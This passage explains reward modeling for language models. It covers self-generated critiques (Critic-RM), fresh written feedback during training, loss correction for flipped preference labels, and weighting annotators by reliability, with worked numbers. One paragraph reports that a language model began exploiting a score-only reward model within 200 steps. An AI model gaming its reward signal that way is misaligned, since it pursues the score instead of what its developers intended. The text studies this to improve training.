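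*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Critic-RM, a method designed to avoid depending on a stronger critic. A model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score. The researchers keep the critiques whose scores agree with the human preference label, then have the model combine them or select the best. The model first learns to write such critiques, then learns to predict a reward from an answer and its critique.

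Critic-RM scored 90.5 on RewardBench, compared with 86.4 for an ordinary reward model and 87.3 for the researchers' own version of Ye and colleagues' method. All three used the same preference data and starting model. Averaging the rewards from 32 critiques instead of one raised Critic-RM's score only slightly, to 91.0.

The filter makes Critic-RM depend on the labels. If annotators preferred the football answer that names England, the filter would keep critiques that defend England and discard those that correctly favour Spain. Even when the label is right, a critique can pass the filter for the wrong reason, which is why RM-NLHF and EnGRICH later compared the content of critiques with points that people had made. Model-written critiques therefore save writing time but do not correct bias in the preferences.

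### Fresh feedback during training

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the language model towards answers that annotators never saw. Ye and Benton (2026) addressed this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* by collecting new written feedback during training. They trained a small model against a reward model of similar ability, had an expert review the small model's latest outputs, updated the reward model with the reviews, and continued training.

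Strong language models stood in for the human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for alignment experiments. To set an upper limit, the researchers trained each small model directly on its expert's scores, which took around 100,000 reviews. They then measured how much of the resulting improvement the method with fewer reviews recovered.

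For stories, fine-tuning the reward model on the reviews recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, fine-tuning recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Putting the expert's guidance in the reward model's prompt used fewer resources but recovered at most about 35 per cent of it.

The written feedback made a large difference. When a reward model was trained on the same amount of data but only on the scores, the language model began to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. A reward model trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both.

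This seems to contradict NVIDIA's failure to improve a reward model by having it copy annotators' justifications, but the texts were very different. Opus discussed an output's merits at length and then chose a score, while NVIDIA's annotators usually stated a verdict and briefly defended it. Human experts who wrote long assessments before scoring might produce text as useful as Opus's, but Ye and Benton didn't test people.

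The same expert model supplied the feedback and measured success, so the experiment couldn't reveal a bias in the model's judgments. It covered two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. The method would still require a lot of work from human experts. For stories, the version that needed the fewest reviews started with 3,000, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each, and needed another 1,500 at every update.

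### Correcting for a known flip rate

When better labels are too expensive, a developer can allow for errors in the loss. Let $d$ be the score of the answer that the label favours minus the score of the other. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(d)$, treats the label as the annotator's real judgement. As before, random flips at a known rate $e$ turn a true preference of $\sigma(d)$ into a recorded one of $e+(1-2e)\sigma(d)$, so the model should predict the recorded one:

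$$\text{loss}=-\log\big(e+(1-2e)\,\sigma(d)\big).$$

In the earlier example, flips at a rate of 0.2 reduced an 80 per cent preference to 68 per cent and the score gap from 1.39 to 0.75. The corrected loss is lowest when $0.2+0.6\,\sigma(d)=0.68$, so $\sigma(d)=0.8$ and the score gap $d$ returns to 1.39.

The correction also weakens the effect of labels that contradict the model's scores. If a label contradicts a three-point gap, the ordinary loss pushes the scores with a strength of 0.95 and the corrected loss with only 0.12, because the label is probably a slip. This helps when the model is right, but if the model is confidently wrong, the correction also weakens the label from the one annotator who noticed a bug.

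The method fails when the chance of an error depends on what the answers contain. In the earlier example of shared bias, careful annotators would have chosen the confident wrong answer 38 per cent of the time, but the actual annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time. A developer who assumes that 20 per cent of labels were flipped at random will estimate the true preference for it as $(0.57-0.2)/0.6\approx0.62$, which increases the wrong answer's lead.

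To fix this, the developer would need separate error rates for confident and plain answers, and for flips in each direction. The developer can't get these rates from the labels alone, so someone would have to judge a sample of similar pairs carefully. Estimating $e$ from disagreement between annotators doesn't solve the problem either, because people who share a bias agree with one another.

### Trusting some annotators more

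Developers can also give reliable annotators more weight. If annotators err independently and annotator $i$ is wrong with probability $e_i$, the most accurate vote between two equally likely answers gives that person a weight of

$$w_i=\ln\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

Suppose one annotator is wrong 5 per cent of the time and two others 30 per cent. Their weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the first always outvotes the other two. The weighted vote is wrong 5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for a simple majority.

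Estimating each person's error rate, $e_i$, is the hard part. Questions with known answers give good estimates, but someone has to prepare them. It takes less work to treat the majority verdict as correct and count how often each person disagrees with it, but those estimates depend on the majority being right.

Weighting can also reduce the influence of a legitimate minority. Suppose ten people rate 100 jokes as acceptable or offensive. On 20 of the jokes, three annotators recognise an insult to their community that the other seven don't find offensive. If everyone agrees about the remaining 80, the three appear to be wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the others have a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, each member of the minority has a weight of 1.39, compared with 2.94 for each member of the majority. The minority's share of the vote falls from 30 to 17 per cent, even on the jokes they understand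 best. This happens without anyone deciding that their opinion should count for less, and it can't be seen in a data set that records only the weighted result.

As with the rap lyric, whether this is an error depends on whether the labels should follow a company's policy or measure what a community thinks. The danger also applies to factual judgments, because a specialist who regularly spots bugs that four colleagues miss will look like the least reliable of the five. Filtering out inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk.

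Developers can avoid penalising people for their values by estimating reliability only from questions with checkable answers. These estimates are still a poor guide to whose judgement to trust on taste or offence, since someone who is careless about dates may be good at recognising insults. For questions of taste or offence, developers can leave the votes unweighted and train the reward model on the proportion of votes for each option. They can also keep every original label so that later users can recalculate the result with different weights.
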